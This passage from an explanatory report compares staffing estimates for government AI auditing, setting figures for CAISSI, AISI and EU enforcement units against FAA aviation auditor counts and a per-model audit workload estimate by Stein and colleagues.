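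A second method uses estimates of audit work instead of revenue. Stein and colleagues asked 11 people from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profit groups how much work it would take to audit one model. For a high-risk future, the estimates included four demanding kinds of test, each requiring 10 to 100 people for a month. Together, these tests would require about 3 to 33 FTE per model, so a government that tested six models a year would need 20 to 200 FTE for them alone. This method is probably a better basis for planning, although 11 people is a small sample and their answers date from early 2024.

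Comparisons with other industries also need to count the same kinds of staff on both sides. The figure of 1,800 aviation staff is an estimate of the auditors in two Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divisions that employ 6,494 people in total. Stein and colleagues left out staff who write rules or take enforcement action. CAISSI's 20 to 80 people look much smaller next to 6,494 than next to 1,800.

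| Aviation figure | What it includes | Multiple of CAISSI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| 6,494 people | Everyone in the two FAA divisions | 81 to 325 |
| 1,822 FTE | Their estimated auditing staff | 23 to 91 |
| 600 to 900 FTE | Auditing staff, scaled to the AI industry | 8 to 45 |

For a fair comparison with either of the last two rows, CAISSI's figure should also exclude people who write guidance or represent the United States abroad. Some of the 71 people in the EU's two enforcement units would also need to be excluded, because they do legal work that Stein and colleagues left out of the aviation estimate.

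AISI's 250 people don't necessarily meet the recommendation of hundreds of auditors, because that total includes policy staff and other non-auditors, and the recommendation was for a country with an AI industry as large as America's. The shares of technical staff are also hard to compare. About 36% of AISI's staff are technical, compared with 70% to 90% of the auditors in aviation and medical devices. But Stein and colleagues counted most specialist roles as technical, including aviation safety inspectors, so an AISI biosecurity specialist who writes no code might be technical by their definition but not by AISI's.
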